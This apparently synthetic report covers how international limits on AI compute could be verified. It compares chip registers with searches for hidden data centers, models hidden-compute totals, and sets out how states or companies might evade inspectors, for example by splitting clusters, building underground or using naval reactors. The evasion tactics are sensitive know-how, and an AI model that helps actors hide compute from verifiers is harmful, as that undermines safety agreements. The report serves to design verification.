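# Chip accounting and facility detection in verifying limits on AI compute

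## What an agreement on AI compute has to verify

Limits on AI compute cap the computing power ("compute") that anyone may use to build or run artificial intelligence systems. Researchers have drafted several international agreements around such limits, mostly because they fear that much more capable systems could do catastrophic harm. A state is unlikely to accept a cap unless it can verify that its rivals keep to theirs.

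Verification relies mainly on two methods. *Chip accounting* means registering the specialized processors that run AI and tracking them from production to retirement, so that missing ones can be noticed. *Facility detection* means finding the sites that house those processors, either from outside signs such as cooling equipment, power draw and heat, or from human sources and records.

### Why the limits fall on chips

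A model, the trained core of an AI system, is a file of numbers. Developers produce it by *training*, which means running a vast amount of arithmetic over a body of data and adjusting the numbers. Using the finished model is called *inference*. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and no inspector could count the copies. Algorithms spread even more easily, because people can publish them or remember them. But the processors that do the arithmetic are physical objects in racks. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues base their case for hardware rules on this difference. They argue that because compute is a physical asset, states can put verifiable controls on it more easily than on data or algorithms. They add that specialized chips outperform other hardware by so much that a serious developer needs them.

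The market for these chips also makes verification easier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialized and frontier development takes thousands of them. Few firms can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only ASML builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use.

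Drafters usually write the cap in floating-point operations (FLOP) rather than chips. A *compute threshold* is the number of FLOP above which an agreement requires registration, monitoring or a ban. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Outsiders cannot observe these operations directly, but the total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and running time. A job that keeps 1,000 chips busy for 30 days would keep 30,000 chips busy for about one day, ignoring what the larger group loses to coordination. A verifier who knows how many chips an actor holds can therefore calculate the most training that actor could have done in a given month, without inspecting any code.

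Compute is only an indirect measure of the danger an agreement is meant to limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that even perfect proof that a model used fewer than a set number of operations would not show that the rule addresses the danger. The operations needed to reach a given level of capability also fall over time, threefold each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. If that held for three years, 1,000 chips would do what had taken 27,000. Their draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms, and any limit on chips alone would have to tighten over time.

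### Where governments stand in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no treaty provides for counting AI chips. The United States and China, the two countries such a treaty would most need, are holding talks on AI, but not on counting chips. The talks began at the Beijing summit of May 2026, where China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome and Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in nearly identical texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times's *US and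 China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel was still not working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

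Governments try to control where chips go in order to deny them to rivals. In mid-November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The United States and nine partners also signed a declaration that month promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, VOA reported. Neither measure lets the United States and China check each other's chips. Researchers are working on mutual checking, but Shih, Song and colleagues write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need research, testing and engagement with the authorities. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not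 exist yet.

### What each method observes

An *AI chip*, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A *data center* is a site that houses computer servers and their power supply and cooling. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*. One unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, according to Scher and colleagues. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, or about one kilowatt per chip, including its share of the server's power.

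Chip accounting starts from a *register*, a list of the chips that an agreement covers, with the identity, owner and location of each. The verifier compiles it from production records, sales records, inspectors' counts and, in some proposals, signals from the chips themselves. This requires cooperation from manufacturers and owners. If an owner never reports a chip, the verifier can discover the omission only by comparing the register with a separate total of what the factories shipped.

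Harack and colleagues class satellite imagery and intelligence operations as unilateral techniques, meaning that a verifier can use them to look for facilities without the consent of the state under scrutiny. Satellite images can also be used to check official accounts. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, compares company announcements with images of two large sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, and finds inconsistencies with the activity on the ground. The images show a building and give some idea of its size, but analysts have to infer the number of chips from power and cooling, and they can't see from above what work the chips do. Large sites are also much easier to detect than small ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has large water-cooled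 chiller plants that look out of place on a building of its size, while 100 H100-equivalents fit into a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

An agreement needs to establish both who owns AI chips and where they are, and public research has got much further with ownership. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to their owners, but the facilities in its catalog of data centers house only 15 percent of the stock, around 3 million chips. The catalog covers only large sites with good public evidence, and an intelligence agency would surely locate more.

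### Five routes to a violation

*Hidden compute* is computing power that the verifier does not know about and that someone could use for a violation. An *evader* is a state, company or group that tries to keep compute outside the agreement. It can build up hidden compute in four ways. A fifth route to a violation is to break the rules using chips that the verifier has already counted.

| Route | What the evader does | Layer meant to close it |
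|---|---|---|
| Withheld chips | Leaves chips it already owns out of its first declaration | The opening inventory, a count of all covered chips on the day the agreement starts |
| Unregistered production | Gets new chips out of the factory without an entry in the register | Monitoring of chip factories ("fabs"), packaging plants and memory makers |
| Diversion | Moves registered chips away from their declared owner or place | Location checks by inspectors, cameras or the chips themselves |
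| Exempt hardware | Assembles gaming processors, older accelerators or clusters too small to report | The rule on what the register covers, with checks on power and heat |
| Forbidden workloads | Runs a banned job on declared chips at a declared site | Monitoring of what the chips compute |

Most published schemes are less detailed than this. Koopmanschap and Barten, following Scher and colleagues, divide the work into finding existing chips, tracking new ones and preventing misuse of monitored ones. That division is sound, but it barely addresses hardware that nobody has to register, and under it a chip can count as accounted for once it reaches a monitored site.

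**Withheld chips** create a problem of trust as soon as an agreement begins. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary declarations cannot settle it, since each of the two great powers will assume that the other is holding something back. Their draft therefore adds supply-chain records, intelligence, whistleblowers, monitoring of power use, and challenge inspections, which are visits to places the verifier finds suspicious. They argue that the old stock matters even if new chips soon outnumber it many times over, since the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. Falling compute requirements strengthen this argument, because a hidden stock that is too small for a dangerous training run today may be large enough in a few years.

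The small number of suppliers helps most in detecting **unregistered production**. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every covered chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation. They judge that this would currently be enough, partly because governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. However, their scheme assumes inspectors at every relevant plant. Bessent told CNBC, as AsiaOne reported, that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia chips available to them while China tried to build up its own chip industry. Counting output only in Taiwan would miss whatever that industry makes.

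A listed chip could still be **diverted**. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech and a high-tech way to check for this. Inspectors with access to a data center could start immediately, counting the chips and leaving cameras behind. Alternatively, the chip can reply to servers in known places, whose operators estimate its distance from the time the reply takes. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so someone who extracted that key could fake the location. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, assesses such checks for another purpose, enforcing American export controls against large-scale smuggling.

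**Exempt hardware** results from the need to limit which chips and sites an agreement covers. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement to name certain processors as AI chips and exempt the rest, as US export controls do, and perhaps to exempt sites with few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics processors (GPUs, the chips in gaming computers) from their analysis and leave open whether anyone could commit a violation with them. Exempting small sites creates a risk of *distributed training*, in which chips at several sites train one model and exchange data over ordinary networks. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could join others in a large training run. Requiring more owners to register their chips would make this harder, but inspectors would have many more owners to check, and no proposed rule would prevent it entirely.

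To detect **forbidden workloads**, a verifier has to check that declared chips did what their owner says they did. Searching for sites doesn't help with this, because the verifier already knows where the chips are. Inspectors might rerun a sample of the declared jobs, or add up the chip-hours the owner has accounted for and show that too few remain for a violation. The tools are immature. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computations as unverifiable if states tried today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect evaders to get around the technical devices until research has advanced substantially. In the meantime, a crude fallback is to cut the power to a site whose work nobody can verify.

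### The question between the two methods

Anyone who wants to use withheld, unregistered or diverted chips has to put them in a building with electricity and cooling, so facility detection is a second chance to find chips that chip accounting missed. If the register lists every chip and its true location, does facility detection have anything left to find? If some chips are missing from the register, how much must verification rely on facility detection?

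The answer to the first question is close to "nothing", apart from exempt hardware, but that assumes an ideally complete register. If a very good register missed 1 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, about 200,000 would be unaccounted for, counting each chip as one H100-equivalent for simplicity. An evader could put them into 20 sites of 10,000 or into 2,000 containers of 100, and link the containers by distributed training if the losses were tolerable. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, satellite analysts would find most of the 20 sites if they were undisguised, but could not tell the containers from ordinary equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the success of verification depends on the search for hidden sites, whereas Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable than looking for secret data centers.

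## Counting chips or finding sites: the arguments and a test

Scher and Thiergart observe that small sites are hard to find, as do Koopmanschap and Barten, but the two pairs draw different conclusions from this. Their positions are closer than they seem, partly because they concern different chips. They still differ on how many chips each layer of verification would miss, and a simple calculation can show when each layer matters most.

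### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart imagine an evader who splits a banned training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. This would cost more than using a single site, but they judge that a state could easily afford to pay, say, 30 percent more. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal it. The evader might not have to build any sites, since by an estimate they cite about 500 data centers already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. A state could also bypass the grid by using reactors like the US Navy's, which number at least 100 and have electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. The 20 sites together would need about 120 megawatts.

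Clusters also become easier to hide over time because chips need less power to do the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite an Epoch AI figure that computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the work of a 6-megawatt site would need only about 0.6 megawatts after five years.

These are judgments. Scher and Thiergart did not test whether analysts could find such a cluster, and they expect, without measuring it, that a state could hide the extra cooling. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, is more hopeful. It concludes that several methods together make it highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret. The conclusions may differ because they consider different methods. According to Baker and colleagues, distributed training makes satellite images and the inspections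 that follow from them less effective, but whistleblower programs and records of who has held each chip can still work when the clusters are small. Twenty sites also probably need more builders, electricians and operators than one, and any of them might talk. The claim that small sites are hard to find is therefore more convincing for satellites and power meters than for informants.

Chips are also closer to what an agreement regulates. Scher and Thiergart cite a Goldman Sachs figure that more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI. That share has probably fallen as companies have built more AI capacity. But a rule requiring inspection of every data center above, say, 5 megawatts would still cover hundreds or thousands of buildings, many without AI chips and some running a government's classified networks. If a state let inspectors in, the inspectors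 would end up looking for AI chips and asking what those chips were doing, so Scher and Thiergart think it simpler to monitor the chips from the start.

This reduces cost and intrusion, but a data center without declared AI chips is a good place to hide some, because it already has power, cooling and guards. Inspectors would now presumably skip some of the 500 large data centers that could host a hidden cluster.

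The last reason is the narrow supply chain. Fewer than 20 factories make the processors, according to a count Scher and Thiergart use, so inspectors could register new chips at the source. A comparable bottleneck for buildings would be hard to find. But registration at the factory would miss chips that companies already own. Scher and Thiergart recognized this problem in 2024 and urged governments to start tracking existing chips at once, including the resale of H100s, and to offer universities and start-ups incentives to move small holdings into large data centers.

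They think an agreement would benefit from monitoring both the construction of data centers and the chips themselves. They prefer tracking chips mainly when dealing with rival states. Where the situation is less adversarial, as when a government regulates its own companies, they think monitoring data centers may be enough. A company that breaks domestic law can't count on the state to hide its sites or lend it a naval reactor.

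### Why the search for sites may fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware capable of a violation must be inside a *control regime*, meaning monitored sites where someone can detect and stop violations. They divide the work into three sub-problems, state what would solve each, and name a last resort for two of them in case monitoring fails.

| Sub-problem | Solved when | Last resort |
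|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from the control regime | No monitored site violates the agreement | Shut the site down |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | All new chips that could contribute to a violation go to monitored sites | Halt chip production |
| Detecting hidden capacity | The verifier has found all existing capacity above the threshold and brought it under monitoring | None: nobody can shut down a site that nobody has found |

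Koopmanschap and Barten's argument is mostly about size. For each policy, they ask at which compute threshold it stops working, which they call its *enforcement breaking point*. Detection fails first because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings it could be mistaken for. Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips both work chip by chip, so in principle the number of chips an evader needs makes no difference. A low threshold would make secret chip factories more practical, since a small output would be enough. But they expect such a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the data center its chips would go to.

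How soon detection fails depends on the agreement. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare ban training runs above a FLOP limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. They also find that the proposals concentrate on preventing escape and pay less attention to the other two sub-problems. They argue that if nobody can find hidden sites, the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show. They do not conclude that research should concentrate on detection, because progress may be harder there than elsewhere.

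This ranking is too generous to chip tracking. Even if inspectors check chips one at a time, they will miss some, and the same error rate does more harm as the threshold falls. If a register is meant to cover 20 million chips and a violation takes 100,000 of them, the verifier must miss less than 0.5 percent, but if a violation takes only 1,000, the verifier must miss less than 0.005 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that an evader who needs fewer chips can acquire them more easily, for example during transport. But they assume that states have successfully put the solutions into practice, and they leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Without that assumption, tracking could fail before the search for sites does.

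### Where the two positions meet

Koopmanschap and Barten note that if chip acquisition is under control, a verifier needs detection only when a state enters the agreement, because no new chips can reach unmonitored sites afterwards. Scher and Thiergart similarly would locate chips once, through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then make sure they stay under monitoring. On both accounts, verifiers would search for sites only to find chips that existed before the agreement and that their owners did not declare.

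Part of the dispute is over labels. Koopmanschap and Barten count sales records and company documents among the ways of detecting hidden capacity, whereas Scher and Thiergart class following an H100 from one buyer to the next as chip tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten also use chip accounting, rather than satellite images, to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They subtract the number of chips that researchers can trace to an owner from the number produced.

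Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes both options. A verifier can show that chips could not have reached undeclared places, or it can find them once they are there. The first option requires ruling out every way of getting them there: a factory that understates its output, undeclared machines in a declared factory, a secret factory, removal from a data center or a truck, and an owner who keeps chips reported as destroyed. The second requires looking for more than secret data centers, because an evader could also place undeclared chips among declared ones, build a secret room at a declared site, or move chips out of a room just before inspectors reach it. Baker suggests combining the two approaches for redundancy.

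Baker and colleagues separate declared uses of compute from undeclared ones, then divide the undeclared uses by whether the cluster itself is known or undeclared. An undeclared cluster can be inside a known data center or stand alone, and satellite searches are useful mainly for finding those that stand alone. Even for these, Baker and colleagues rely more on verifying the *chain of custody*, the record of where each chip has been and who has owned it. Inspectors would check random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. Satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites would be supplements, because an evader could get around them. But evasion can create new witnesses. For example, a state that built a data center under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work.

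The authors agree on more than their conclusions suggest. They all want a count of chips and some search for sites, and none of them expects the search to find every small cluster. The importance of the search depends on how many chips are missing from the opening inventory and how many more go missing each year.

### Adding up hidden compute

The routes by which chips escape the verifier can be written as one sum:

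> Hidden compute = opening stock missed + production missed + chips diverted − hidden chips worn out or found + usable hardware outside the register

Every term is in H100-equivalents. The first three terms count chips that owners withheld at the start, chips that factories have since made without registering them, and chips that owners have diverted. A diverted chip stays in the sum even after an inspector notices it is missing, because someone can use it until the verifier finds it.

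The search for sites affects only the deduction in the sum. Its great advantage is that it can remove a hidden chip whichever route the chip took, but if good accounting has left only 3,000 chips unregistered, even a perfect search reduces the sum by only 3,000. The last term, for exempt hardware, includes only what an evader could gather and use for a violation, after the losses from linking machines not designed to work together.

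A verifier can't observe the chips it has missed, so each term is an upper estimate, the number it could have missed without a visible discrepancy in the records. A worldwide total overstates what any single evader has, because a million hidden chips split among fifty unconnected owners do not make one hidden cluster. A verifier worried about one state should add up only the chips within that state's reach.

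Forbidden work on declared chips must be accounted for separately because those chips aren't hidden, but the amount can still be large. If the operators of 20 million declared chips left 1 percent of the running time unexplained, that time would equal 200,000 chips working around the clock. An evader could use some of this time in addition to any chips it had hidden.

Two papers, one by Baker and one by Baker and colleagues, warn that small violations can add up in this way. Suppose that a banned project needs 200,000 chips, and that withheld stock, missed production, diversion and exempt hardware could each supply 60,000. No single route would be enough, but together they would supply 240,000. Baker and colleagues propose a buffer, in which the limit for each part of the verification could be half the limit for the whole. That works for two parts, but with four routes, each would have to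 stay below a quarter of the total, or 50,000 chips.

### Finding the binding layer

Baker and colleagues treat a verification scheme as about as good as its weakest part, because an evader will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. They add that this rule ignores differences in cost between routes and the possibility of combining several small violations. The rule helps estimate whether someone would notice a particular violation, but not how many chips could be hidden or how that number changes over the years.

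For that purpose, the *binding layer* is the verification layer whose improvement would shrink the sum most. One way to find it is to halve each layer's error in turn and compare the results. In an invented example, an agreement starts with 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, and the opening inventory misses 1.5 percent of them. Factories make another 20 million every year, and 0.5 percent of these never enter the register. Owners also divert 0.1 percent of the chips on the register each year. For simplicity, the example assumes that no chips wear out, the verifier finds none of the hidden ones, and there is no other usable hardware outside the register.

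| Time since the start | Opening stock missed | Production missed | Chips diverted | Hidden compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300,000 | 0 | 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 year | 300,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 420,000 |
| 3 years | 300,000 | 300,000 | 120,000 | 720,000 |
| 5 years | 300,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 1,100,000 |

Over one year, the opening inventory contributes the most error. Halving its error would remove 150,000 chips from the total unaccounted for, compared with 50,000 for halving the error at the factories and 10,000 for halving diversion. Missed production equals the opening gap after three years and exceeds it from then on. Over five years, halving the factory error would remove 250,000 chips, while halving the opening inventory's error would still remove only 150,000. The factory error becomes larger, even though factory inspectors miss a share only a third as large, because it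 recurs every year and the opening inventory's error occurs only once.

Diversion starts slowly but accelerates, because it takes a share of all registered chips and the register keeps growing. At 0.1 percent a year, it matches the initial gap after five years. If no chips were ever retired, it would overtake missed production after nine years.

These dates depend on the assumptions. If factories doubled their output each year, missed production would catch up with the opening gap after two years instead of three. Wear would also bring the date forward. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year, the original 300,000 would fall to about 219,000 in three years, while new ones kept arriving from the factories. The halving test also wrongly treats all improvements as equally difficult. Going from 1.5 to 0.75 percent in an inventory of old chips might take years of work on sales records,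 or only information from a single defector. Where a verifier can estimate what each improvement requires, it should compare how many chips each one removes for the same money or the same degree of intrusion.

The best choice also depends on when the verifier makes it. In the example, a verifier who reviews the agreement after three years faces 720,000 hidden chips, and improvements at the factories cannot recover chips that have already left. Halving the factory error from then on would prevent another 100,000 from disappearing over the next two years, and halving diversion would prevent 90,000. A search that found one in six of the hidden chips would remove 120,000 at once, more than either measure. On the first day, the same search would have removed only 50,000, a third of what a better opening inventory could achieve. Whether a search could find one in six depends largely on how the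 evader has housed the chips.

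## Deciding whom to catch: states and private evaders

How an evader houses its chips depends on what it controls. A company needs a landlord, a power contract and usually a building permit, all of which leave records with outside parties. An army can put the same chips on a base that already has guards and generators. A verifier therefore has to decide which kind of evader to catch before it chooses its methods, because that determines which records it can trust. For example, electricity bills are good evidence against a company but poor evidence against a state that owns the utility.

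Most published designs assume the evader is a state. Scher and Thiergart expect well-resourced governments to attack the verification scheme, and leave weaker opponents to future work. Baker and colleagues also look for methods that would work against a state determined to hide a violation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) separates commercial firms, well-resourced private groups and nation-states. Using a scheme built for states against private evaders would send foreign inspectors into places where a local court order would be enough. Using a scheme built for companies against states is a worse mistake, because it relies on evidence that a cheating government could forge.

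According to Scher and Thiergart, the United States could avoid the harder problem for a while if it kept its lead through export controls and strong security around its models. It could then control frontier development by regulating its own companies. That would not last long if Scher and colleagues are right that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a pause by the United States alone.

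Whom to catch also depends on how many chips a violation takes. At about $31,000 per H100, 10,000 chips cost $310 million, which few private groups could spend in secret. If a violation takes only a hundred chips, they cost about $3 million, which thousands of firms could afford.

### What each evader can do

| Route | Company or private group | State |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld chips | Spreads ownership over shell companies, but the sellers keep their invoices | Tells its agencies to declare nothing, and classifies or rewrites domestic records |
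| Unregistered production | Has to bribe or deceive people at somebody else's factory | Understates the output of its own factories, if it has any |
| Diversion | Buys from smugglers or ships through countries with weak controls | Moves chips by military transport and keeps inspectors waiting at the gate |
| Exempt hardware | Collects gaming processors or runs many small clusters | Does the same with a larger budget |
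| Forbidden workloads | Rents chips from several cloud providers under different names | Orders a provider to run the job and keep quiet |

A state's main advantage is control of its territory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aircraft and drones need access to airspace, which a state can deny, and that monitoring power use requires the utility's help. Satellites can operate without the state's permission, but the state can try to hide a data center from them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists countermeasures such as building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or placing the data center inside a power plant. A rich company could try these too, though it would have to explain the construction to local officials.

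States also have more power than companies over people who know about a secret project, because they can imprison an employee who talks rather than just sue. Baker and colleagues think the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a project needs and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues expect that a determined evader might physically or digitally cut its staff off from the verifier, and suggest regular in-person interviews to counter this.

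Not every state has all these powers. A country without advanced chip factories has to buy chips abroad, much as a company does, and leaves the same kind of invoices with foreign sellers. Rival intelligence agencies also watch governments and armies all the time but have little reason to watch a mid-sized logistics firm.

Private groups benefit from this obscurity and from being able to choose where they operate. Rented computing power suits them well. Ansari rates cloud providers' usage records as a monitoring tool available to authorities today, but each provider has records only of its own customers. A customer turned away by one provider can split the work among others or go to another country. Someone who rented 2,500 chips from each of four providers could use 10,000 in total. A chip count would not reveal this, because every chip would be registered and in its declared place. Authorities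 would need to check customers' identities and add up each customer's use across providers.

### Domestic authorities and foreign inspectors

Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by whose consent they need. A country can use satellites, customs data and financial intelligence without asking the country it suspects. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers require the suspected country's permission. Location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips require an agreement on hardware.

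The state where a private evader operates (the host state) can investigate largely without the evader's consent. Its officials can order a utility to hand over meter readings, look up building permits, subpoena a distributor's sales records and search a warehouse. Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to see complete sales records, while foreign inspectors might check only samples. They expect a similar difference in interviews. Police can also pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, but doing this across borders would infringe the other country's sovereignty. Location tracking through updates to the chips' built-in software would also help more against private owners than against states, which could probably defeat it, although a private owner could refuse the update.

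Foreign inspectors depend on the treaty for access, and a government can delay or refuse it. Baker and colleagues note that verifiers could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the treaty could make refusal a violation. This gives inspectors some leverage but does not get them into a facility. They have to look abroad for evidence that the suspected state cannot alter, such as the manufacturer's accounts or the exporting country's customs data.

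### An evader that has to stay hidden

Even a state usually wants to keep its cheating secret, and a verifier can exploit that. The idea comes from cryptography, where Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, consider parties who want to compute something together without showing each other their data. Earlier work mostly assumed either that everyone would follow the protocol, though they might snoop, or that a cheater would do anything to succeed. Protecting against the second kind takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell add a *covert adversary*, which will cheat if it can avoid getting caught, and they think this describes many business, political and diplomatic settings.

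Their protocols guarantee honest parties at least a fixed probability, called the *deterrence factor*, of detecting any attempt to cheat. In one protocol, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation and the other party opens all but one. A party that falsifies one copy escapes this check only if that copy is the one left closed. With a second safeguard set to match, the deterrence factor is one half for three copies and about nine tenths for ten.

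Random inspections of data centers can work in much the same way, so a verifier need not make every violation impossible. In the simplest version, an evader holds back when the chance of discovery, multiplied by the loss from being discovered, exceeds the gain from cheating. If the gain is 50 and the loss is 100, in whatever units the evader cares about, the verifier needs a better than 50 percent chance of discovery. It can reach that over time, since a 5 percent chance each month adds up to 46 percent over a year and 71 percent over two years, if the months are independent.

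The calculation assumes that the evader keeps its gain even if caught. If discovery wiped out the gain, a chance of being caught of just over one third would be enough to deter it. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about bank robbers, who have less to fear if they can keep the money. A trained model is easy to keep, because its owner can copy the file before anyone seizes the chips. An inspection during the training run therefore deters more than one afterwards.

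Ansari similarly argues that security hardware should make tampering evident, not impossible. The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

### Where deterrence fails

Most warning signs have innocent explanations, whereas the simple calculation assumes that a discovery is beyond dispute. Suppose a country has 500 sites each drawing a steady 10 megawatts, including smelters, paper mills and ordinary data centers, and one of them hides an AI cluster. A screening method that flags the hidden site 90 percent of the time, and each innocent one 2 percent of the time, would raise about 11 alarms, about 10 of them false. These error rates are invented. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training.

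Domestic police could visit 11 buildings in a few weeks. A foreign verifier has to make a diplomatic request for each alarm, perhaps to enter a military site that the state has other reasons to keep closed. The accused state can also dismiss a correct finding as another false alarm. Deterrence therefore depends on the chance that the verifier raises an alarm and other governments believe it. If the verifier has a 60 percent chance of raising an alarm but other governments would believe it only half the time, that chance is 30 percent.

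An evader may also expect to win before anyone can respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower, either of which can secretly resume development. In the main example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a secret advance that succeeds at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own program and both end up in the race. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is discovered in time, so a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating.

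At that level, however, an attempt would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That rate may be acceptable if both governments calculate as the model assumes, but not if one of them misjudges its chances. Holding the success rate to 5 percent would require monitoring about eight times as intense.

The time available for discovery also shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret program that starts later moves faster. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. If the two countries start level and any lead is decisive, no finite amount of monitoring deters either. The percentages show that deterring a close rival takes much faster discovery than deterring a distant one. They are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and the model has no false alarms.

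Finally, a state may stop hiding and openly leave the agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations in the 1990s, and that North Korea then withdrew from the treaty and came under international sanctions. Discovery did not stop the program. To make leaving harder, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. They admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and mention stronger options such as switches that would let each side permanently shut off the other's chips.

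A state that openly leaves the agreement needs no hidden compute, because it can use the chips it declared. The remaining parties could still use the register to estimate roughly how fast that state could move, but only switches, confiscation or force could stop it.

### The same 10,000 chips in a company and an army

Suppose a company in a country that has signed the agreement hides 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the country's military hides another 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that each 10-megawatt cluster would fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. At full speed, either cluster could pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft in about 28 hours.

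A company evading the limits bought its chips from a manufacturer or server firm, so the authorities can begin with the invoices. If the buyer was a shell company, bank and tax records may lead to its owner. The authorities can also ask the utility for new 10-megawatt connections, compare them with permits, and search the few buildings that the permits don't explain. For clusters of this size, Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, satellite images and interviews as very useful to domestic authorities. They rate power monitoring and whistleblowers as helpful but not dependable.

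If the company splits its chips among 100 containers, the power and building records lose most of their usefulness, but the invoices still show 10,000 chips. Verification therefore depends mainly on chip accounting, and the search for sites mainly locates chips that the accounts show to be missing. Registration also needs to be fast. Scher and colleagues would have owners register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100. These deadlines roughly match the time each size of cluster would need to reach the limit, which is about 1, 12 and 117 days.

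A military can keep its cluster off the public grid and out of permit files, and its government can answer every question from inspectors with consistent false records. Satellites may still detect the site, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner actively conceals them.

Where the chips came from then matters most. If they came from abroad, the foreign seller's accounts may show more chips than the country declared. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified programs will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. The verifier again relies mainly on chip accounting, but only on the records that the state can't alter. If the military got the chips from the country's own factories, there are no foreign accounts to check, so the verifier needs inspectors inside the factories. For chips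 made before the inspectors arrived, it has little except intelligence and informants.

Deterrence also differs between companies and states. The company's directors risk prison and the loss of their business, and their own government can impose both. The penalty for a state depends on what other states would do, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for sanctions and, as a last resort, force. Against a nuclear power, a rival's threat to resume development is more believable.

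### When a state shelters a private evader

The host state's powers help only if it uses them. A government might ignore a company's hidden cluster because it expects to benefit from the results, or it might pay for the cluster itself. To outside observers, either may look like poor enforcement.

A company whose government only tolerates its evasion still has to obtain chips, probably from abroad, and it employs civilians who can leave the country, so foreign invoices and informants remain useful for detecting it. If the government also supplies chips from its own factories, a guarded site and secrecy orders, the verifier should treat the project as a military one, even if it is nominally private.

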